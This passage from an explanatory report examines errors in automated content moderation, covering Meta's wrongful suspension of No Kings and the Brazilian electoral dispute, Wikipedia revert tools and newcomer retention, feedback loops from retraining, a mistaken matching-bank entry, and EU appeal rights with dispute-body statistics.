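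Meta apologised and gave two explanations. That evening its spokesman Andy Stone said that accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone said that Meta's security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes a fuller statement in which he said this had "resembled automated bot traffic".

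The later explanation fits the group's reply better, because a tool can read a lot without posting anything. In both versions, the filter used a high rate of activity as a proxy for abuse. A protest movement is likely to be most active on the day of its protest, so such a filter is most likely to silence it by mistake when doing so causes the most harm.

The Brazilian dispute began on 10 October, when President Lula's campaign complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent in the runoff, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign's main allegations were that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts and that its automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into ones calling him a future president (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). On 15 October the court ordered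 Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. Four days later the court found Meta's response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate.

Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026) reports that these errors had deactivated some of Lula's advertisements. Meta told the court about 17 measures, including a promise to have a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, or about US$1.3 million. Maia's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (2026) reports that the judges found Meta had missed deadlines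 and supplied incomplete and opaque information. O Dia's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões nas eleições* (2026) adds that the reporting judge in the case said Meta had not guaranteed equal treatment of the two campaigns.

People who suspect political bias can cite more than these two cases. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted relative to Bolsonaro's. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined the claim that they were merely technical. Legum lists other admitted mistakes that affected Trump's critics or opponents of his associates, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by his son-in-law. He also describes Meta's efforts to stay close to Trump, such as donating $1 million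 to his second inauguration. Meta did not answer Legum's question about whether the administration had contacted the company over No Kings.

But Meta's errors have also hit the right. In January 2024 it permanently suspended the Instagram account of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, for fraud and deception. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, reports that Meta restored the account later that day after a public outcry. This happened a year before Trump returned to office, so it doesn't rule out a later change. Bolsonaro's campaign also joined the Brazilian case, arguing that Meta had treated it unfairly. The Hansons' English lessons and the Gazeta's job listings had no obvious politics. A company that makes as many mistakes as Meta will make some that affect politicians, and a list of Trump's critics who were suspended can't show whether his supporters fared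 better.

Unequal treatment also doesn't require a motive. If one campaign behaves more like a spammer, a filter will restrict it more often even if nobody at the company prefers its opponent. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need to know how often Meta wrongly restricted each side's accounts when they behaved similarly, and who changed the filters and why. Part of the court's complaint was that Meta had not supplied adequate information. The public evidence so far supports a claim of unequal effects in Brazil better than a claim of deliberate favouritism, and it establishes neither for No Kings.

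### The people harmed by missed violations

Removing too little also harms people, often members of the same groups whose speech filters wrongly flag. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services missed much of the implicit hatred directed at LGBTQ people while flagging harmless text that mentioned them. The services also often missed hatred of disabled people. Raising the threshold for removal would spare more of these groups' speech but expose them to more abuse.

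Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how much hate speech Twitter left up. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet by Twitter's own policy. On average across the languages, 0.29% were hateful, which amounted to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day.

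Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Those calling for violence were no more likely to have disappeared than the others. The 20% that had disappeared are weak evidence of Twitter's efforts, because the data don't distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from those that users deleted themselves, and harmless tweets had disappeared almost as often. Twitter evidently could remove content when it chose to, since being a scam raised the chance of removal by 29 percentage points and adult content raised it by 17, while the effect of hatefulness was close to zero.

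German tweets help test the argument that NetzDG's heavy fines made platforms excessively cautious. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in the languages of countries without a comparable law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the authorities had mostly fined companies for reporting and procedural failures, not for leaving illegal posts up. Platforms could still have removed too much lawful speech under the law, but the threat of a fine did not noticeably increase the removal of hate on Twitter.

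Software alone would not have solved the problem. No threshold on any classifier the researchers tried gave both high precision and high recall, and the newer language model GPT-5.1 caught most hate only by flagging a lot of harmless text. But the classifiers ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so people could find many of them by reading a small share of all the tweets.

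The researchers simulated such a system with deliberately expensive assumptions. Three people review each selected tweet, and each reads 100 tweets an hour. Reviewers earn $20 an hour for English, and the wage for other languages is adjusted for purchasing power. The staff Twitter reported would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, the study's measure of exposure. The table shows the annual cost of preventing 80% of that engagement.

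| Tweets covered | Estimated annual cost | Maximum fine used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million | 10% of global turnover (UK Online Safety Act) |
| English | 1.3% of revenue, or about $66 million | 10% of global turnover (UK Online Safety Act) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million (NetzDG) |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money. Their estimate relies on tweets from a single day and assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears and make reliable decisions, although the study's own annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful. More human review also means more people reading abuse for a living. EFF is critical of automated moderation but says its main benefit is sparing human moderators some of that work. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports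 of outsourced moderators who earned as little as $1.80 an hour.

These figures are for catching hate speech, but the same assumptions give a rough idea of what preventing wrongful removals might cost. Three readings at 20 cents each come to 60 cents a post. If 90% of a filter's removals are correct, reviewers must check about ten to find one mistake, so preventing each wrongful removal costs about $6, provided reviewers recognise the mistake. For a platform that removes two million posts a day, checking every removal would cost about $440 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of Meta's $201 billion revenue last year. However, videos would take longer to review than tweets, and posts that did break the rules would stay up while they waited for review.

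## Do the errors reinforce themselves?

A wrongful removal does more damage if it makes the next one more likely. A filter might drive away the people whose posts it misjudges, or its mistakes might end up in the data that developers use to train its successor. Errors reinforce themselves in this way only if the filter changes the people, posts or data around it and those changes lead to more wrongful removals. There is fairly good evidence that filters cause such changes, but much less that the changes lead to further errors.

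| Possible loop | Evidence that the filter changes people, posts or data | Evidence that this causes more wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Good contributors leave | Moderate for newcomers, but observational | Weak |
| Developers retrain a model on past removals | Strong that a model's flags affect people's decisions | Plausible but apparently unmeasured |
| One mistaken entry in a matching bank removes every copy | Strong, from a case that the operator admitted | Strong for copies of the same image, weak for anything else |
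| Users change their wording and filters widen in response | Many examples | Thin |

Feedback can also correct errors. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) likens a moderator to the controller in an engineering system, which observes the current state, compares it with a target, acts, and observes the result. AOL corrected its ban on "breast" in roughly this way. But moderators can correct only the errors they see, and few wrongful removals come to their attention.

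### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases in which a model changes the thing it predicts. For example, a prediction that newcomers will misbehave can affect which newcomers stay.

Suppose 100 people join a forum every month, 90 of them well-meaning and 10 spammers. A model predicts what share of newcomers are spammers, and the forum treats newcomers more strictly when the prediction is higher. Stricter treatment drives some well-meaning newcomers away. At the end of each month, the developers retrain the model on the newcomers who stayed.

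| Predicted share of spammers | If 1% of well-meaning newcomers leave per point of predicted risk | If 5% leave per point |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one month | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| After two months | 11.1% | 55% |
| After three months | 11.1% | 100% |

When people react mildly, the prediction rises slightly and then settles, but when they react strongly, every well-meaning newcomer leaves by the third month and the model correctly predicts that all remaining newcomers are spammers. These numbers are invented, but they show that a loop's effect depends on how strongly people respond, so it isn't enough to establish that the loop exists.

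### Newcomers who left Wikipedia

The best-known evidence that people do respond comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers can undo, or "revert", one another's edits. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the site's defences against vandalism had driven away well-meaning newcomers.

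Those defences included bots that reverted edits automatically. By 2012 the busiest, ClueBot NG, was rejecting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools helped people work faster, such as Huggle, which shows users suspect edits one after another and lets them reject each with a single click. Only the bots are filters in the sense used here, because a Huggle user decides whether to reject each edit.

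The researchers took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They and some volunteer Wikipedians read what each newcomer had done in a first editing session, with the dates hidden so they couldn't judge one period more harshly than another. They sorted the newcomers into four categories: vandals, people who did damage for fun, people who tried to help but produced nothing useful, and people who made valuable contributions. The last two categories counted as "desirable". When five coders judged the same 100 newcomers, 93.6% of their ratings agreed with the group on who was desirable.

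| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Edited again two to six months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

A fall in the quality of newcomers doesn't explain this change. The share of desirable newcomers dropped from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed about the same while reverts rose and survival fell.

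Tools also made a growing share of the reverts of desirable newcomers, rising from none in 2006 to 40% by 2010. This mattered partly because Wikipedia's custom is to discuss a revert on the article's talk page. When newcomers tried to do so, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% to 67% of the time, depending on the year. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the ordinary web page, replied 53% of the time, and users of Huggle replied 7% of the time. Another 918 newcomers tried to start discussions with bots, but none of the major bots could answer.

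### Did the tools drive them away?

The percentages for 2006 and 2007 come from very few people. About 80 newcomers in each half-year were desirable, so the number reverted rose from about five to about 15. The margin of error on each change is nearly as large as the change. But survival stayed low in later years, so the fall in survival was probably not a fluke.

Reverts alone also seem too rare to explain the fall in survival. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted rose by 12 percentage points. If a quarter of those additional newcomers would otherwise have stayed, and all of them left because of the revert, survival would have fallen by only about three points. It fell by 14. Reverts could explain more of the fall if they mostly affected the newcomers who were most likely to stay. Deletions of newcomers' articles, which the researchers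 counted separately, may also explain some of it.

To separate the possible causes, Halfaker and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a newcomer survives. For desirable newcomers, a revert multiplied the odds by about 0.6. A revert made with a tool had an additional coefficient of −2.16 (standard error 1.09, *p* = .047), which multiplies the odds by a further 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from about 0.01 to 0.97, so the added effect of the tools could be anywhere from very large to negligible. The estimate for all newcomers is much more precise, but that group includes the vandals whom the tools were meant to deter. Later newcomers were also less likely to survive even after accounting for reverts, so something else was changing.

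The data are observational, and editors may have used tools on worse edits than they reverted by hand. People using tools such as Huggle also made most of the tool-based reverts. The coders had the impression that most reverts of desirable newcomers happened because the newcomers had misunderstood Wikipedia's norms, so many of these reverts may have been correct under its rules. The study is therefore better evidence that a brusque process discourages people than that a filter's false positives discourage them.

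### Other wikis and later years

TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated much of the analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, where anyone can start one. Newcomers whose edits were reverted were again less likely to keep editing, by almost the same amount as on Wikipedia. Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), a summary of the work, explains that the 769 wikis tended to grow and decline at similar ages but in different calendar years, which makes it unlikely that Facebook or smartphones caused the pattern.

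The replication supports the link between reverts and departures, though TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. It couldn't test the effect of tools, because Wikia had too few of them. But wikis with hardly any automation also declined, which weakens the case against the tools. The University of Washington (2025) describes later work by Hill's team in which many kinds of collaborative site grew steeply and then declined after five to seven years. In a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Hill argued that communities decline because they become less open to newcomers, and that this may be a rational response to the problems they face as they mature.

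Two more recent studies looked at what helps newcomers stay. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports a Wikipedia experiment that prompted people to add a source before saving an edit. Making the prompt available reduced reverts of new content by 8.6%. Contributors who saw it and saved an edit were 16% more likely to return and make an unreverted edit in their second month, although this figure leaves out anyone who gave up on their edit at the prompt.

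*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) estimates that a reply from a mentor makes a newcomer 1.8 percentage points more likely to edit an article in the next two weeks. The estimate is observational and sensitive to method. When the researchers counted the two weeks for unanswered newcomers from when those newcomers asked their question, answered newcomers appeared 8.1 percentage points less likely to edit.

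The English Wikipedia's number of contributors has held fairly steady rather than spiralling downwards. In Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers*, the researcher Ryan McGrady writes that it has been about 40,000 since 2010. He does see signs of strain. The number of administrators has fallen from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800, blocks last longer on average, and bots now block many proxy services in advance, which occasionally shuts out people who are acting in good faith.

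Departures don't necessarily make a filter's errors more common, either. In the earlier example of a million posts and a filter with a 2% false positive rate, if half of the legitimate posts disappear because the people who wrote them leave, wrongful removals fall from 19,800 to 9,900 and precision rises from 31% to 48%. The filter works as before, but an operator who looked only at its errors would think it had improved. The errors would reinforce themselves only if the operator responded to the higher share of abuse by making the filter stricter.

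### Deleted comments on Facebook

On Facebook, automated deletion seems to have reduced later rule-breaking without driving many people away for long. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng (who worked at Meta) and West studied 412 million comments that American adults posted in English between June and August 2022.

Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement gave each comment a score. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from the default view. Above a higher one, it deleted the comment and either warned the author or, if the author had a recent violation, suspended them for a day. A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is very similar to one that scores just below it, so comparing what happened after each comes close to a randomised experiment.

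The threshold alone didn't determine whether a comment was deleted, because user reports and other systems could also lead to it being removed or kept. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per person. The table shows the actual estimates, with the average just below the threshold in brackets where the researchers gave one.

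| Effect of a deletion | Later comments that Facebook hid or deleted | All later activity |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | −0.12 (0.23) | −4.6 comments and posts (13) |
| First-time offenders, next 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0, not statistically significant |
| Repeat offenders, next 28 days | −0.28 | −9.8, not statistically significant |
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments | −0.95 (1.5) | −13.2 comments (27.7) |

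In the first week, first-time offenders had about half as many further comments hidden or deleted as they otherwise would have. In short threads, other participants also had fewer comments removed, which suggests that deleting one comment can stop an argument from escalating. Deleting a comment had no detectable effect in longer threads, and hiding one had no detectable effect in threads of any length.

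Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people gradually went back to commenting as much as before. The data are consistent with this, but the 28-day estimate for first-time offenders ranges from ten fewer comments and posts to six more, so a lasting loss is possible. The study also averages over everyone whose comment Facebook deleted, and people who had done nothing wrong may have reacted differently from actual offenders.

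Facebook's own systems also determined what counted as a later violation. A user who learned to disguise threats would appear to have reformed, as would one who stopped making harmless jokes that the classifier flagged. The Facebook results don't contradict those from Wikipedia, because the two groups had very different ties to their sites. The Facebook users near the threshold were posting or commenting about 13 times a week, while the Wikipedia newcomers were in their first editing session.

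### Retraining on past removals

Past removals are a convenient source of training data because each already has a label, but those labels can be wrong. The calibrated classifier described earlier scores every post containing a certain slur at 0.6 and removes them all, so 40 of every 100 removed posts are harmless. If one in 20 of the wrongly silenced authors appeals and wins, the platform restores two posts and records the other 98 as violations, including 38 harmless ones.

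A new classifier that learns from these records will score such posts at 0.98, even though nobody has found out anything new about them. The operator can then no longer spare the harmless ones simply by raising the threshold to 0.9, which would have worked with the old classifier, although it would have spared the abusive ones too.

The model also influences people's decisions. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied a feature that highlights suspect edits for patrollers on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A machine-learning system called ORES scores each edit, and edits above certain thresholds get a coloured flag. As in the Facebook study, they compared edits just above and just below each threshold. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

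| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | About 6% | About 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | About 25% | About 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | About 73% | About 80% |

The lowest flag roughly tripled the chance that somebody would revert an edit, compared with unflagged edits of almost the same quality. Some of the extra reverts must have caught damage that patrollers would otherwise have missed. The flags also made patrollers rely less on whether an editor had an account. Near the lowest threshold, patrollers reverted 13.5% of unflagged edits by unregistered editors and 4.6% of those by registered editors. For flagged edits, the rates were 19.2% and 14.3%.

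To look for mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid a revert. For unregistered people, the share of reverts that others contested this way fell slightly at the two higher thresholds, from 3.08% to 2.81% at "likely damaging". The researchers take this as evidence that flags reduce false positives. But the flags also increased the number of reverts, so a smaller contested share doesn't necessarily mean fewer contested reverts. For registered editors without a profile page, many of them new, the lowest flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, while the share that others contested didn't detectably change. The number of contested reverts must therefore have roughly tripled.

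ORES largely avoided learning from such reverts. Volunteers labelled many of its training examples without seeing who had made the edits, and its developers assumed that edits by established editors were harmless. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, instead trained a model to predict whether an edit would be reverted, using six months of edits from 2022 in 47 languages. To reduce bias against people without accounts, they trained one version only on those people's edits. But ORES was in use at the time, and if its flags still influenced patrollers as they had two years earlier, the new model partly learned which edits ORES had flagged. This is an inference, since the researchers did not measure it.

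Wikipedia now also has an Automoderator, which uses models of revert risk to revert edits automatically. According to an announcement on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track software changes, each edition could choose between two models from November 2025, and the newer one was expected to revert more edits with fewer false positives. If developers later used Automoderator's reverts as examples of bad edits to train its successor, the successor would learn from Automoderator's own decisions. They could prevent this by leaving those reverts out, or by having people label a random sample of edits without seeing the models' scores.

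Retraining can also improve a model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses simulated recommendation systems to show both outcomes. In one simulation, the system kept receiving accurate new information about users' interests, and its original bias disappeared. In another, the system's recommendations distorted the record of what users wanted, so people could keep receiving a type of content only because they had clicked on it before. A moderation model resembles the first system if it learns from fresh human judgements, and the second if it learns from unchecked removals. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits of language models' actual decisions, so that people can correct the models in retraining.

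### One bad entry in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It reworked the national police crest to show three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook removed the comment because the image matched a fingerprint in a stored collection, or bank, meant for material from criminal organisations. The comment had received three views and no complaints.

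According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer put the image in the bank by mistake, although Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree. The software then removed every copy it found. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and Meta's reviewers granted 210 (98%) of the appeals. The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost, because a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke a different rule.

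Appeals usually provide little evidence about uncontested removals, but these removals were all of the same picture, so 210 successful appeals were strong evidence that the others were wrong too. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then reversed all the removals and the penalties that came with them. It barred the Board from publishing the total, saying the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

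A bad entry in the bank repeats one person's mistake each time a matching image is removed, but those removals don't make the entry more wrong or add other images to the bank. The damage depends on how many people share the image and how long the entry stays in the bank.

The consequences for users can build up, however. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that an account's record of violations can determine later penalties, and that violations recorded by automated systems can accumulate quickly enough to get it disabled. Banks can also guide the reviewers who judge a matching post, which might lead them to repeat the original mistake, although few did so with the cartoon. An error could also spread between companies. The digital rights group CDT (2022) notes that Meta participates in a shared database of fingerprints, but that it is unclear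 whether Meta's own bank includes those entries.

By June 2023, some of Meta's teams were using an "appeals circuit breaker". According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, this feature stops action on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, until people have reviewed them again. For some established banks, Meta also identifies entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. It refused to publish its banks' error rates broken down by content policy, saying that the figures could cause confusion without more context. The cartoon shows that one error can spread widely, but without those rates outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

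### Coded wording and wider filters

People who know or guess what a filter flags can change how they write. The Oversight Board's paper on automation gives examples such as "unalive" for death, "c0vid" for the disease, "dinner parties" for anti-vaccine groups and "accountants" for sex workers. Some of these disguises protect harmless conversations from crude filters, while others hide abuse. Facebook left up a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves because its systems failed to detect the meaning of a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag and a caption about curtains that hang themselves.

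The errors reinforce themselves if moderators respond by banning the new words people adopt to avoid the filter. A filter that blocked "accountants" to catch posts about sex work would also block people asking for help with their taxes. Sex workers would then choose another term, but "accountants" would stay blocked. The evidence that this happens often is mostly anecdotal.

A filter can also adapt without simply blocking a wider range of posts. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that monitors several signs that abusive language has changed, then retrains its classifier on a mix of high-risk and informative examples. In tests, it detected more toxic posts than an unchanged classifier or one trained on a random, balanced sample.

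Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, offer a mathematical model of how users respond to a filter. A user has something she wants to say, represented by a position *x*, but gains attention by shifting her post towards a popular and harmful trend. If she posts *z*, her payoff in the simplest, one-dimensional case is

*z* − *c*(*z* − *x*)²,

where *c* is how much she dislikes distorting her message. If the filter removes the post, she loses the first term. Without a filter, her best choice is *x* + 1/(2*c*). With one, she may tone the post down until it just passes.

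Suppose that higher numbers mean more inflammatory posts and that *c* is 1. The table shows what two users would post.

| Filter removes posts above | User whose real view is 0.2 | User whose real view is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Posts 0.7 | Posts 1.4 |
| 0.5 | Posts 0.5 | Posts 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Posts 0.3 | Lets the filter remove her post |
| 0.1 | Posts 0.1 | Lets the filter remove her post |

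A moderate filter brings the milder user's post closer to her actual view, because she no longer exaggerates for attention, but a very strict one makes her understate it. The other user gives up once the filter drops to 0.3, because the attention isn't worth toning down her post that far.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a filter never increases distortion, compared with having no filter, among users whose real views it allows. But stricter filters silence more people, and finding the best compromise is computationally hard even for simple filters. In a toy example with users spread evenly over a disc, as a very strict filter becomes looser, it reduces distortion by more at first and then by less, while the share of speech it permits keeps rising.

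The model describes a single round, in which the platform sets its filter and users respond, so it doesn't cover any later widening of the filter. It also assumes that changing a post changes what the post expresses. But someone who writes "unalive" changes the word that the filter checks and keeps the meaning, with almost no effort. If the platform responds by banning each new word, its list of blocked words keeps growing unless a moderator deletes the old entries.

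## Can the people affected get the errors corrected?

Restoring a post corrects one decision but leaves the filter's word list or threshold unchanged, so the filter will remove the next similar post unless somebody changes it. Most remedies open to users correct single decisions, and there is much less evidence that any of them correct the filter.

### Guidance before posting

The earliest remedy is to check a post before it is submitted, as Reddit's Post Guidance tool does while the author is writing. Moderators set the conditions (in r/AskReddit, for instance, a title must end with a question mark), and the tool shows a message or blocks submission if the draft doesn't meet them. The author can then see the problem and reword the post.

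*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with the tool in 33 communities that had chosen to adopt it. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit. Between 24 July and 28 August 2023, anyone who opened the form to write a post in one of these communities on a desktop computer entered the experiment, and half of them got the tool. The researchers followed each of the 97,616 people for 28 days.

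| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

AutoModerator removed 35% fewer items by people who had the tool, and other users reported their posts 9% less often. Moderators review both the removals and the reports, so their workload probably fell, although the experiment didn't measure their time. The number of items that moderators removed manually did not detectably change.

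Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out: some people gave up on posts that moderators would have removed, while others reworded theirs just enough to get past AutoModerator, so moderators had to remove them instead. Among people who submitted at least one post, those with the tool had 17.7% more posts removed by moderators. This fits the explanation, but the comparison is no longer properly randomised because the tool affected who submitted a post.

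The number of posts that stayed up rose by 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 11.2%), and newcomers benefited about as much as regulars. But the table also implies that the group with the tool had about 8,200 fewer posts removed and only about 1,260 more that stayed up. The rest of the difference consists of posts that people never submitted. Many of these would have broken a rule. If a rule was faulty, though, some people with legitimate posts also gave up, and there was no removal to appeal or count.

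Post Guidance doesn't correct a faulty rule either. If the tool had covered comments, the Reddit user who called himself a "europoor" would have learned which word was blocking his comment and could have picked another, but the blocked word would have stayed on the list of racist terms.

### Notice and reasons

Reddit doesn't automatically tell authors when a moderator or a filter removes their posts, according to *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019). At the time, most communities didn't tell them either. A removed post still appeared on the author's own profile page, so authors might learn of the removal only if they looked for the post in the community and couldn't find it.

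The researchers surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it happened, and 29% expressed some frustration. People who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Those who received no notice tended to invent theories about how moderation worked, which reinforced their dislike of it.

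According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' summary, a companion study found that users whose posts were removed behaved better after receiving an explanation. Both studies support giving reasons, but neither shows that reasons reduce wrongful removals. Jhaver and colleagues did not check whether the removals were correct, so a persuasive explanation for a mistaken removal would have counted as a success. The survey also can't rule out that communities which explain their removals make fairer decisions to begin with.

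### Rights under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they restrict a post or account and to let them appeal. The notice, called a statement of reasons, must give the facts and the rule the platform relied on, say whether it used automation, and explain how to contest the decision. Platforms must also give notice when they demote a post or otherwise limit who can see it, so a shadow ban without notice would generally break the law.

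The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. People in the EU contested 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 50 million of them, or 30%.

A user who loses an internal complaint, or skips that step, can go to an independent dispute settlement body. Tech Policy Press' *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026) counts eleven such bodies, all currently free to users because the platform pays regardless of the outcome. The platform only has to engage with the process in good faith. It does not have to follow the decisions, because experts and policymakers feared that binding decisions would create a private court system.

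These rights aren't limited to the largest platforms, although small companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules. The largest platforms have further duties and answer to the European Commission. Reddit joined that group in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). It is less clear how much the Act helps someone whose post a community's volunteers removed, because its duties fall on the platform.

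People can also go to court. Unlike the dispute bodies, courts can fine platforms that fail to comply with their orders, as Brazil's electoral court did with Meta, but few people will sue over a deleted comment.

### How often the dispute bodies side with users

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, handles disputes over moderation decisions on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, interpreted in light of human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour without reviewing the post.

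Most of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are defaults. The table uses figures from its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), and the last row includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

| What the user contested | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Platform overturned, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
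| Suspension of an account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

The 59% is more informative than the 88% of all decisions that users won if defaults count as victories, or the 17% in which the Centre found the platform wrong if only reviewed cases count. But the 59% mostly concerns posts that platforms left up. For wrongful removals, the relevant figure is 52%. That rate was highest for posts about restricted goods and services, at 65%. It was 43% for harassment and bullying and zero for misinformation, where the Centre reviewed only 12 cases.

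The 52% suggests that platforms leave many mistakes uncorrected, at least among the cases that reach an outside body. It is not an error rate for filters, because it covers only cases where the user felt strongly enough to go to that body and the platform had sent the content. People also made some of the original decisions.

More recent figures are higher. Between October 2025 and September 2026 the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases it could review (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). It initially accepted more than 19,600 of the disputes and reviewed content in nearly 5,000 (Mercer, *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*, 2026). More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases were about suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the Centre found violations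 in 86% of those. Without them the overturn rate would still be about 71%, but that figure also mixes removals with refusals to remove, so it doesn't show that wrongful removals became more common.

People who lose an account rarely get a real review. In the year to March 2026, Meta sent Appeals Centre Europe content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre says platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. It has since noted some improvement by Meta. In the year to September, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items it needed to review content that was no longer publicly available, and received two. YouTube, which Google owns, had earlier objected that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, Black Belt News Network reported.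 YouTube and the Centre later signed a data-sharing agreement.

Users who win a dispute may still not get their post back. A Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it the following March. TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out a decision to restore a Romanian user's post and remove the penalty from their account. But platforms don't consistently report what they do after a decision. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about suspected hate speech that platforms had left up, and the Centre knew of only a handful that a platform had acted on.

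The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (2026), carried out by outside researchers, concludes that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. Its five problem areas include the sharing of case information and the implementation of decisions. The Commission has also secured commitments from Meta to make its internal complaint system easier to reach, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. In December 2026 it began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole Act, which will cover complaints and dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

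### What the Oversight Board can change

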